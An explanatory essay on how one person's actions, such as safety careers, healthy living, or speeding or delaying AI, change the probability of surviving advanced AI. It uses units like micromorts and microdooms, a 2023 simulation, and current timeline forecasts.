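# How much one person's actions change the probability of surviving advanced AI

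## The ways an action can change the odds, and the units that measure them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, and "advanced AI" means AGI or anything stronger. Some researchers expect it to cure most diseases and perhaps ageing. Some, often the same people, think it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody knows how large that danger is. Bostrom (2026) considers starting risks from 1% to 99% in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

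Most writing on surviving advanced AI concerns what governments and companies should do. A smaller literature, much of it blog posts and working papers, covers how one person's choices change the chance of survival. Those choices might include taking a job in AI safety, donating money, doing work that speeds AI up, campaigning to slow it down, or taking better care of one's health. These actions work in different ways and most of their effects are tiny, so comparing them requires a common framework and unit.

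### Three factors

To live past the arrival of advanced AI, a person has to stay alive until it comes and then come through the arrival itself. Since the year is unknown, the chance of doing both is a sum over all the possible years:

P = Σ a(t) × s(t) × (1 − r(t))

In this formula, a(t) is the probability that advanced AI arrives in year t, and s(t) is the probability that the person is still alive when it does. The last term contains r(t), the risk at arrival, which is the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, given that it arrives in year t. People in the field call the spread of a(t) over the years a timeline. The values of a(t) may add up to less than one because advanced AI might never arrive, in which case the person lives and dies much as people do now. The formula slightly understates the probability of bare survival, since some existential catastrophes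 would leave people alive.

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous 2023 post, uses the same elements to simulate one life year by year. Bostrom's models also use them, comparing ordinary deaths before AGI with the risk of launching it, which falls as safety research advances.

An action can change any of the three factors. Safety work (research, engineering or policy work to reduce the danger) lowers r(t). Giving up smoking raises s(t). Capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, shifts a(t) towards earlier years, and a successful campaign for a pause shifts it towards later ones. A shift in the date is the hardest change to judge because the other two factors depend on the date. If AI arrives ten years later, safety researchers have had ten more years to work, so r is probably lower, but more people have died before it arrives.

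How much that matters depends heavily on age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts the chance of dying within a year, called the mortality hazard, at 0.13% for a reference person aged 30 and 2.8% for one aged 75. Over ten years, these yearly chances compound to 1.6% for the younger person and 37.5% for the older. The figures average men and women. In the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, a man of 30 is more than twice as likely to die within the year as a woman of 30 (0.21% against 0.09%), while at 75 the relative gap is narrower (3.4% against 2.4%). Both tables assume that death rates stay constant, so they leave out any medical progress before AI arrives.

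Now suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI arrives either in ten years or in twenty, with equal probability, and that the risk at arrival is 30% at the earlier date and 20% at the later one. With survival rates from Arias and colleagues, the formula gives these chances of living past the arrival:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 10 or 20 years, equally likely | 72.7% | 27.6% |
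| The same, with risk at arrival one percentage point lower at both dates | 73.7% | 28.0% |
| Arrival certain in 10 years | 68.9% | 43.7% |
| Arrival certain in 20 years | 76.5% | 11.5% |

Lower risk helps both people, though it helps the 75-year-old less because they may die before advanced AI arrives. A later date raises the younger person's chance of survival by a few percentage points and cuts the older person's already poor chance by more than half. The size of these effects depends on the invented inputs, but the same conflict arises whenever waiting reduces the risk at arrival by enough to outweigh the risk of dying during the extra years for the young and not for the old.

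### Micromorts and microdooms

One person's actions rarely change any probability by a whole percentage point. Risk analysts had the same problem with everyday dangers and adopted the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death for one person, which turns awkward decimals into whole numbers. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, credit the unit to a suggestion that Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, made in the 1970s. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* dates the term to 1980, the year of a book chapter on life-and-death decisions that Howard later cited. Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, proposed using the unit to talk to patients about treatments, and for comparison gave a figure of about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles.

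The 30-year-old faces about 3.5 micromorts a day from ordinary mortality, and the 75-year-old about 76. According to Scientific American, running a marathon adds seven, which equals two days of ordinary risk at 30 and a little over two hours' worth at 75.

A microdoom, the equivalent for humanity, is a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe. The term comes from attempts to estimate what a career in AI safety achieves. Because the change is absolute, averting one microdoom counts the same whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 19.9999% or from 70% to 69.9999%.

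About 8 billion people are alive. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, then averting one microdoom saves, in expectation,

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives.

That is roughly the number of people who die worldwide every 70 minutes, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. It is an average over possibilities. In one case in a million the action saves everyone, and in the rest it makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The figure is also slightly too high, because some of the 8 billion will die of other causes before advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in ten years, those deaths lower the figure by at most 8% at the present death rate. A larger correction applies for anyone who thinks much of the danger comes from catastrophes that people would live through, since averting those would not literally save lives.

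Averting one microdoom barely improves one's own chance of survival. It lowers any individual's risk of death by at most one micromort, which is the risk the 30-year-old faces in about seven hours of ordinary living and the 75-year-old in about 19 minutes. Averting seven microdooms reduces one's own risk by at most as much as skipping a marathon.

### Basis points and log-odds

People who compare whole projects or funds often prefer a larger unit borrowed from finance, the basis point, which is 0.01 of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%*, a question put to effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time), used it to compare causes. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that asteroids carry about a one-in-a-million risk of existential catastrophe this century, so eliminating that risk would be worth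 about a hundredth of a basis point. *.01% Fund*, a proposal for a new grant-making body, set the minimum for a project at one basis point, assuming everything went well.

Basis points and microdooms measure the same thing on different scales, so they always rank projects in the same order. Log-odds can rank them differently. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is a bit, and a project that doubles the odds adds one bit. Some of the people most pessimistic about AI favour this unit. They picture the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, that humanity moves along as it does more and better work. On a log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, so equal amounts of progress count equally even where the chance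 of survival barely changes.

Three projects show how far apart the units can be:

| Chance of survival | Basis points | Microdooms averted | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| From 50% to 51% | 100 | 10,000 | 0.06 |
| From 99.8% to 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The project that starts from even odds is ten times as good as either of the others in basis points, but only about one-seventeenth as good in log-odds. If two projects start from the same known risk and their effects are certain, their ranking is the same in both units, because a bigger rise in the chance of survival is always a bigger rise in log-odds.

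In practice, people don't know the starting chance of survival. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. One project would double the odds of survival if the chance is 0.1% and do nothing otherwise. Another would add one percentage point if the chance is 50% and do nothing otherwise. Averaging bits favours the first project, but it raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.05 of a percentage point, while the second raises it by 0.5. Absolute units are therefore the right ones for choosing between actions. Log-odds are better for judging how much progress a piece of work represents, but one bit of progress is worth about 167 times as many microdooms when the chance of survival is 50% as when it is 0.1%.

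### Risk over what period?

One objection to microdooms is that they measure total risk, over however long the danger lasts, while people usually estimate what some work achieves over a year or a decade. Changing the unit's scale doesn't fix this mismatch. Two people can agree completely about the yearly effect and still give estimates in microdooms that differ a hundredfold.

Suppose two people agree that a project takes 100 in a million off the risk in the coming year and does nothing after that, but disagree about how long the danger will last. If it ends with the year, the project averts 100 microdooms. If humanity then faces a 5% risk every year for another 90 years, its chance of surviving them is only about 1%, and the project averts about one microdoom, since the people it saves would almost certainly perish later anyway. When a project's effect persists, it averts more if the danger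 lasts longer. A project that takes one in a million off a small yearly risk for as long as the danger lasts averts one microdoom if that is a year, and nearly 100 if it is a century.

This has caused confusion. *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism* collected people's views on how much to pay for reducing risk by one basis point. Most people seemed to mean risk over this century, but this was unclear, and one commenter, Nuño Sempere, had given a range for a reduction in yearly risk.

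The objection is weaker against the three-factor frame, in which people face the risk once, at arrival (a "transition risk", in Ord's term). It is stronger if the danger continues after arrival, for example because each new generation of AI systems brings its own risk of disaster. An estimate in microdooms is therefore of little use without the period it covers.

### Whose survival counts

Whether an action is worth taking also depends on what the person wants. The selfish objective counts only one's own chance and length of life. Bostrom distinguishes two wider perspectives. The person-affecting perspective covers the interests of people who already exist, and the impersonal one also includes all possible future generations. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* groups its readers in a similar way. One averted microdoom is worth at most a micromort to the selfish person and about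 8,000 lives on the person-affecting objective. On the impersonal objective, it is worth a millionth of the long-term future as well.

An action that only lowers the risk at arrival is good under all three objectives, though how good it is varies. The objectives can favor different timing. A selfish 75-year-old wants AI soon, and Bostrom expects the same of the sick and the poor, who have less to lose from a gamble. The person-affecting objective combines the interests of old and young. Under the impersonal objective, it hardly matters who is alive when AI arrives, so the calculation depends almost entirely on r(t) and very little on s(t). *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* estimates that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

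Versions of the person-affecting objective differ in whose deaths they count and in whether they measure lives or years of life. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* considers an extinction a hundred years away and counts the deaths of everyone alive then, but not the descendants they would have had. An objective restricted to people alive today gives such a distant catastrophe almost no weight. To measure years of life, Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without advanced AI, and 1,400 years if AI brings rejuvenation and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The 8,000 lives in a microdoom then amount to 320,000 years of life on the first assumption and 11.2 million on the second.

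## A 2023 simulation of one person's chances and its list of six actions

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, also titled "Immortality or death by AGI", applies the three factors to a single life. Its pseudonymous author, born in 2001 and living in the United States, modelled their chance of living to see medicine solve ageing. The model gave a 43% chance that they would, a 35% chance that AGI would kill them, and a 10% chance that they would die from something else first. An appendix lists six things a person can do about these odds.

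### How the simulation works

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation: a computer plays out an uncertain future many times with random draws and counts how often each ending comes up. One run of a life goes like this:

1. The computer draws a year for AGI's arrival from a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that bunches most of the probability in the nearer years and leaves a long tail of late ones. The median is 2034.
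2. In every year before that, the person may die, with the probability that the US actuarial table gives for a man of that age.
3. When AGI arrives, it either kills everyone or it doesn't. The risk is lower the later it arrives.
4. If people survive, there is an 80% chance that someone eventually solves ageing.
5. The wait for that solution is random too, with a mean of five years, and the person faces ordinary death rates until it comes.

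The inputs vary in quality. The death rates are official statistics. The arrival dates come from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, and the author adjusted a lognormal curve until it looked roughly like the Metaculus one. The risk at arrival is the author's estimate, which they call relatively pessimistic. In that estimate, the chance of survival rises with later arrival dates and levels out at 98%. They chose the 80% "without much thinking". The remaining 20% covers worlds where ageing turns out to be unsolvable, where people decide against solving it, where a later catastrophe prevents it, or where the people now alive are replaced with something considered more valuable.

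For someone born in 2001, the runs ended as follows:

| Ending | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies waiting for the solution | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

In the simulation, 90% of people live to see AGI. 35% of all the people simulated die when it arrives, so the average risk at arrival is about 39%. The other 55% survive its arrival, but a fifth of them, or 11% of everyone simulated, are in worlds where nobody solves ageing.

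Most of the 10% chance of dying before AGI comes from runs in which AGI arrives after 2034. In the Social Security Administration table, only about 2% of men aged 22 die within 11 years, the time from 2023 to 2034, so the half of the runs in which AGI arrives by then can contribute at most one percentage point. The other nine or so come from the later runs, especially those in which AGI takes many decades and the person dies of old age. A young person's chance of dying before AGI therefore depends mostly on how likely AGI is to arrive very late, and the median arrival date is a poor guide to that chance.

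The author considered the men's and women's tables very similar and used the men's. The difference is modest. With the same arrival dates, a woman born in 2001 would have about an 8% chance of dying before AGI. The simulation also simplifies by holding death rates constant, which the author defended by arguing that medical progress before AGI would roughly offset nuclear and biological dangers.

In the model, people born earlier are more likely to die before AGI. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most probable outcomes are death from AGI and the option of living indefinitely. Because of the second, the author argued that a prediction market was underpricing questions about whether particular people would live to 1,000. Someone born around 1990 had a 40% chance of getting the option in the model and perhaps a 60% chance of taking it, which gives a 24% chance of reaching 1,000. That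 calculation leaves out accidents. If people who took the option lived another 1,400 years on average, which is Bostrom's figure, only about half would last the roughly 950 years still needed, so the chance is closer to 12%.

### The "conventional" run

The author also ran the model with less unusual inputs. The risk at arrival starts at 15% for AGI in 2023 and decays exponentially to 1% by 2060, halving about every nine and a half years. AGI also arrives later. The post describes the timelines as twice as long in one place and three times as long in another, but the stated median of 2056 matches only the second figure. The original median was 11 years away, so tripling the wait gives 2056, while doubling it would give 2045.

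With these conventional inputs, the most common outcomes are dying before AGI and living to see ageing solved. The chance of dying from AGI falls to between 1% and 4% for most people. If the curve keeps its shape when stretched, about a third of men born in 2001 would die before AGI. Someone who accepts these inputs therefore has much more to gain from staying alive, and much less from making AI safer, than someone who shares the author's views.

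### Six actions

The author describes each action by the endings it takes probability from and the endings it gives probability to.

| Action | Where the probability moves | Author's guess at the size |
|---|---|---|
| Work on AI safety | From dying from AGI to surviving it | Probably at least "a few microdooms" per person |
| Live healthily and avoid danger | From dying before AGI to living until it arrives | About one percentage point |
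| Do nothing | Nowhere | None |
| Preserve one's brain after dying | In a sense, from dying before AGI to living until it arrives | Not given |
| Delay AGI | From dying from AGI to surviving it, and from living until AGI to dying before it | Not given |
| Accelerate AGI | From surviving AGI to dying from it, and from dying before AGI to living until it arrives | Not given |

A person who lives until AGI still has to survive its arrival. Of every 90 simulated people born in 2001 who reached AGI, 43 saw ageing solved. Each percentage point that healthy living adds to the chance of reaching AGI therefore adds about half a point to the chance of seeing ageing solved and about 0.4 of a point to the chance of dying from AGI. Raising the chance of surviving AGI's arrival by a point through safety work adds more to the chance of seeing ageing solved, nearly 0.8 of a point, because the person has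 already come through the most dangerous step.

Brain preservation, which the author called a weird edge case, fits the scheme awkwardly. It does not keep a person alive until AGI, and it helps only if the preservation technology works and the revived person counts as the one who died.

The author concluded that safety work and healthy living both seem much better than accelerating AI, and guessed that this holds even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. They argued that for altruists, safety work "clearly trumps any other action in this space" because it also benefits other people. They said this applies to altruists who care only about people alive today, and especially to those who also value the long-term future.

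The post doesn't say whether a selfish person should prefer safety work or healthy living, but its guess for healthy living is thousands of times its guess for safety work. It gives no calculation for either guess, so separate estimates are needed of how much a safety career helps and whether healthy living can achieve that percentage point.

Even if AGI arrived tomorrow at no extra risk, it would add less than five percentage points to the 43% chance of immortality for a person born in 2001. Acceleration can only rescue the 10% of lives that end before AGI, and about half of those rescued would go on to see ageing solved. The possible gain is much larger for old people, most of whom would die before AGI on the author's dates. One commenter on the post noted that some selfish people might bet on acceleration, even if a delay for safety had a much higher expected value from an altruistic perspective.

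### Would ageing fall within five years?

Another commenter called the five-year wait an extremely wild claim. They wrote that efforts to slow ageing even in parts of the body have achieved very little, and that experiments on ageing require people to age, however clever the AI that designs the trials. The author had imagined the problem as a quantity of intellectual labour that would get done rapidly once AGI made such labour abundant. Abundant labour wouldn't speed this up if the bottleneck is the time that trials take.

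The commenter has a good point about the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. The model draws the wait from an exponential distribution, in which the shortest waits are the most probable. With a mean of five years, there is an 18% chance that the solution comes within a year of AGI and a 50% chance that it comes within three and a half. A year is too short to show that a treatment keeps people from ageing over decades, unless researchers can trust substitutes such as animal results or blood tests.

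How much this matters depends on the person's age when AGI arrives. With men's death rates, these are the chances of dying during the wait, assuming that the solution does come eventually:

| Age when AGI arrives | Mean wait of 5 years | Mean wait of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 75 | 20% | 59% |

A wait longer than the five years would matter little to a young person, but it would remove much of a 75-year-old's benefit from surviving AGI, and much of their selfish reason to want it early. The model also has an opposite bias, because it keeps death rates at their historical level until ageing is completely solved. In practice, partial treatments would probably arrive first and keep some people alive for the later ones.

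### Does waiting make AGI safer?

The verdicts on delay and acceleration depend on the assumption that risk falls steadily the later advanced AI arrives. The author warned that this assumption is shaky. One reason is a problem known as an overhang. If developers stop building larger systems while chips and methods keep improving, progress may jump when they start again, giving society less time to adapt. Another is that a delay at the leading companies gives other, possibly less careful developers time to catch up. The author accepted that different ways of shifting the date change the probability of survival differently, but the table of actions treats every delay as the same.

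The level of the risk is even more uncertain than its slope. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, while the author gives an average chance of 39% of dying from its arrival. The questions differ somewhat, since AI could kill most people without causing extinction, or take longer than five years. Forecasters also have little incentive to predict extinction correctly, because nobody would be around to reward them. But these reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the risk at arrival were 1%, the post's title would be wrong, because ordinary causes of death would be a bigger danger to its author than AI.

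### What current forecasts do to the model

The arrival dates have become outdated faster than any other input. The post's median of 2034 probably comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). In late October 2025 the question's median was June 2033. In 2026 it moved to November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036.

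FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the medians of well-known forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several of them then moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

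The same group has since moved its forecast even earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with moving the forecast earlier, but he gives a superhuman AI researcher a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

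Other informed people expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, before the METR estimate. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century, the overall median falls in the later 2050s, close to the median in the post's "conventional" run from 2023.

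The next table gives the rough chance of dying before AGI under each forecast. It uses men's death rates, as the post did, and ages at the time of each forecast. The 2023 curve uses the spread that reproduces the post's 10%. The Metaculus row uses a lognormal curve through the median and the later quartile, starting from December 2026. The experts' row counts the 20% chance of no AGI by 2100 as death before AGI.

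| Arrival forecast | Born in 2001 | Aged 30 | Aged 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's, 2023 | 10% | 13% | 54% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | 4% | 5% | 29% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 34% | 37% | 81% |
| Certain arrival at the end of 2027 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4% |

Women's chances are somewhat better, with a 75-year-old woman having about a 25% chance of dying first on the Metaculus dates. The choice of forecast matters a lot for everyone in the table. The 75-year-old's risk rises substantially with every extra year before AI arrives. About two-thirds of the 30-year-old's 5% chance comes from the latest one-twentieth of arrival dates, which are more than 35 years away and which the Metaculus quartiles barely constrain.

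Forecasters who expect AI soon can still see a sizable chance that it arrives much later. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave mid-2032 as his median for the full automation of coding, but also a one-in-ten chance that it would take until 2085 or later. That possibility alone would give a 30-year-old a nearly 10% chance of dying first. Lifland's median is now earlier, but a young person estimating their own chance of dying first needs forecasters' 90th percentiles as well as their medians.

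In this model, AGI is more dangerous the earlier it arrives, so fewer deaths before AGI don't necessarily mean better odds overall. With the conventional risk curve, earlier dates do improve the odds. Replacing that run's dates with the current Metaculus ones cuts the chance that a man born in 2001 dies before AGI from about a third to 4%, and raises his chance of dying from AGI only to about 7%. With the author's own figures, earlier dates can help much less, because only 10% of these lives ended before AGI with the original dates. If the earlier dates raise the average risk at arrival from 39% to more than about 43%, he is worse off than he was in 2023.

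## Taking a job in AI safety

The guess that a person working on AI safety averts at least "a few microdooms" came without a calculation, but other people have attempted one. They estimate the effect of everyone who does safety work, then work out one person's part in it. Their answers run from a hundredth of a microdoom to nearly 300 microdooms. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about how much the field can achieve, and some comes from confusing the effect of an average member with the effect of adding one more.

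### Three models from 2023

The most explicit figures come from models in a 2023 blog post. Its author called the models extremely naive and simple. They assume that AI poses an existential risk of more than 20% and that about 350 people work on reducing it.

The first model has diminishing returns: the total benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. A formula that reproduces the published result, though it is a reconstruction, is

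R(N) = 0.2 × ln(N) / ln(100,000)

Here N is the number of people in the field and R(N) is the absolute reduction in risk that they achieve together. One person alone achieves nothing, and 100,000 people, which the author took as the ideal size, lower the risk by 20 percentage points. The 351st person then adds

0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.0000496,

or 49.6 microdooms, which the author gave as 49.

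In this model, every doubling of the field lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, whether the field grows from 350 to 700 people or from 50,000 to 100,000. Each doubling needs more people than the last, so one person's effect shrinks as the field grows, and is roughly 17,400 microdooms divided by the number of people already in it. The field's ideal size matters much less. If it were 10 million instead of 100,000, the 351st person would still avert 35 microdooms.

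The second model is linear. It assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, so each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10 microdooms. That is lower than the logarithmic model's 49, but the linear model's assumption isn't more cautious, because the same growth lowers the risk by only 5.8 points in the logarithmic model, and the last newcomer averts fewer than two microdooms.

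In the third model, the 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points. The author assumed that 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact, using a Pareto distribution, the lopsided curve that economists use for wealth.

| Model | Assumed reduction in risk | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 20 points with 100,000 people | 49 for the next person |
| Linear | 10 points from growing to 10,000 people | 10 for each newcomer |
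| Skewed | 10 points from the present 350 people | 31 at the median, 269 at the 90th percentile, 286 on average |

### The average worker and the next one

The 286 is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people, so it measures the average effect of existing workers. Someone choosing a job needs to know the marginal effect instead, which is the difference between the field with them in it and the field without them.

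In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people have together lowered the risk by 10.2 points, an average of 291 microdooms each. That is almost the same as the skewed model's average, so the two models give similar estimates of what the field has achieved. The 351st person adds only about a sixth as much as the average of those before them, because the others have already done the most useful things. If diminishing returns reduce everyone's effect by the same proportion, the skewed model's median falls from 31 to about 5 microdooms, and its 90th percentile from 269 to 46.

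An estimate from 2022 had the same problem. Its author, who was considering a career in AI safety, tabulated the expected value of such a career under a range of opinions. The author's own probabilities for AGI were low by current standards: 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 50% within 50. For scenarios in which AI would be misaligned by default (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and safety work plausibly mattered, the author gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster, then divided that by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each one's share is 100 in a million. Multiplying by the 20% chance of AGI within 20 years leaves 20 in a million, or 20 microdooms, and the chance that AI would be misaligned by default reduces the figure further.

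A commenter pointed out that this was an average. With 500 people, the chance of averting disaster would surely be much more than half the chance with 1,000, so the second 500 add less than the first. They suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, perhaps 5–10%.

The 2022 author agreed and added a correction, using a curve on which each additional person adds slightly less than the one before. The curve's steepness depends on how much a field half the size would achieve. If it would achieve 70% as much, for example, the next person adds 38% as much as the average person. For a field of 1,000, the logarithmic model implies that half the people would achieve 90% as much and that the next person adds only 14% as much as the average.

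Another commenter doubted that anyone could work out the shape of this curve. They argued that one brilliant researcher might never make AI safe alone, while an entire organisation might. In that case, returns would rise before they fell, and an additional person could contribute more than the average person. Some of the most pessimistic people have this steep part of an S-shaped curve in mind. Diminishing returns seem the better default assumption for a field of a thousand or more people spread over many separate problems, but a small team that lacks one essential skill could easily be an exception.

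The correction does little harm to the 2022 author's main conclusion, which was that safety work looks tremendously valuable unless someone is confident that the field will be well staffed, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably go extinct soon anyway. Much of the value in the table came from future generations, and those numbers are still enormous after being divided by seven. The correction matters far more to someone who counts only people alive today, or who is comparing safety work with another career that also protects future generations.

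### How many people already do this work?

The figure of 49 is out of date because the field has grown a lot since 2023. The newest full count, from September 2025, covers 113 organisations. It lists about 600 full-time workers in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. With 1,100 people already in the field, the next person would avert about 16 microdooms under the logarithmic model.

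The count has errors in both directions. It leaves out academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation, and it lists 10 technical staff at a university centre where a researcher said there were about 18. It also credits a Cambridge institute with 25 people, though someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant.

The biggest gap in the September count is probably at the large AI companies. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to look for safety staff in online profiles and other public sources. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai identified 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The September count had only about 105 at the first three and didn't list xAI. Glass.ai's definition was broad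 and included security work, temporary fellows and people who protect users' mental health. Even so, three of the companies told Olson that the figures were too low, though none supplied a better number. Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 safety staff there left out many people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI.

The author of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the field at around 2,000 people, based on similar figures heard in several conversations. The logarithmic model gives these results for the different counts:

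| People already in the field | Basis | Microdooms averted by the next person |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | The 2023 post | 50 |
| 1,100 | September 2025 count | 16 |
| 1,370 | The same count, with Glass.ai's figures for the large companies | 13 |
| 2,000 | Estimate from conversations | 9 |
| 10,000 | Hypothetical | 1.7 |

A reasonable update is therefore 9 to 16 microdooms, a third or less of the original figure. In the model, growth from 350 people to 1,100 has lowered the risk by another two percentage points, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that the work has become less useful overall.

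### The input that nobody has measured

All these models take the field's total effect as an input. The 2023 author assumed 20 percentage points in one model and 10 in the other two, and doubling either figure doubles the result. Nobody can check these assumptions against experience, because we can't observe how likely a catastrophe would have been without the research.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives low and middle estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. In the low estimate, a field of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of lowering the final risk by 1%. In the middle estimate, 2,500 people have a 50% chance of lowering it by 5%. The arithmetic treats these reductions as percentage points, so the estimates come to 0.01 and 10 microdooms per person. Both are averages, so the effect of one more person would be smaller.

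A fixed number of percentage points also doesn't work for anyone who thinks the risk is low, because no amount of research can take 20 points off a risk of 3%. The commenter's suggestion that each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining risk avoids this problem.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), written by a first-year university student, uses that approach, with 5% per doubling as the default. The student started from a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe, which they wrongly attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. In May 2026, a member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that a January 2026 forecast of AGI's arrival attributed to the group didn't exist. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources, added a correction and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, but left the rest of the article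 unchanged. They now endorse it only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The method still works with other inputs. For a field of 1,100, with 5% of the remaining risk removed per doubling, the next person's effect depends on the starting risk as follows:

| Starting risk | Whose estimate | Microdooms averted by the next person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in a 2022 tournament | 0.3 |
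| 3% | Experts in the same tournament | 2 |
| 25% | Samotsvety, 2022 | 17 |

The tournament's figures are for human extinction by 2100, which is narrower than existential catastrophe. The 2023 author concluded that, in every model, each additional professional averts at least one microdoom. The first row shows that this conclusion depends on believing the risk is fairly high.

With a risk of 25%, the table gives nearly the same answer as the logarithmic model for 1,100 people, because 1.2 points per doubling is about 5% of 25%. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure. The student took the 5% from the comment on the 2022 table, and the commenter had offered it as an assumption. The student looked for measurements of how much safety research reduces the risk and found none. None of the models allows for safety work that does harm.

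### How much one particular person would add

The student's model is more useful for its account of a career. A new graduate produces less than an experienced researcher, so the model counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher-year, each of the next two as 0.7, and later ones as 0.8. It assumes the career ends when AGI arrives. Someone who graduates in May 2029 and works until early 2033 works for 3.6 years, which count as 1.7 average researcher-years. The student compares this with roughly 15,000 researcher-years for the whole field.

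With a 25% risk, those inputs give about 2 microdooms for the whole career, against 17 in the table above. Both calculations use the same risk and the same effect per doubling, but the table counts the newcomer as one full member of a field of 1,100, while the career model counts them as 1.7 years out of 15,000, a share about eight times smaller. The career model is better for someone who hasn't started yet, because research accumulates and a late, short career adds little to the total. An experienced person who already works at the average level and starts at the end of 2026 would have six years on the same timeline and avert about 7 microdooms.

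Earlier arrival dates hurt the student most. If AGI arrives in November 2030, the current Metaculus median, the 2029 graduate will have done only 18 months of junior work. Those months are worth 0.45 of an average year, so the career averts about half a microdoom. This estimate is somewhat too low, because AGI could also arrive much later and leave the graduate time for a much longer career. But a person who can do useful work now still has a clear advantage over one who needs three more years of training.

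People also differ in ability. The skewed model of 2023 should help account for this, but its figures are inconsistent. In a Pareto distribution, the share of people whose impact exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller exponent α means a more extreme skew. If 10% of people account for 90% of the impact, α should be about 1.05, but the model's published percentiles fit an α of about 0.74.

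That difference matters because a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite theoretical mean. A sample's average tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include someone who outweighs nearly everyone else. If people are spaced evenly along the fitted curve, 350 of them average about 280 microdooms and 3,500 average about 670.

The published average is finite only because the author fixed the total at 10 percentage points for 350 people. Each person's figure therefore depends on how much the top few contribute. On the fitted curve, the most productive person accounts for almost a third of what the field has achieved. If that person were twice as productive and the total stayed the same, the median would fall from 31 microdooms to about 24. With an exponent of 1.05 and the same average, the median falls to 25 and the 90th percentile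 falls from 269 to 118.

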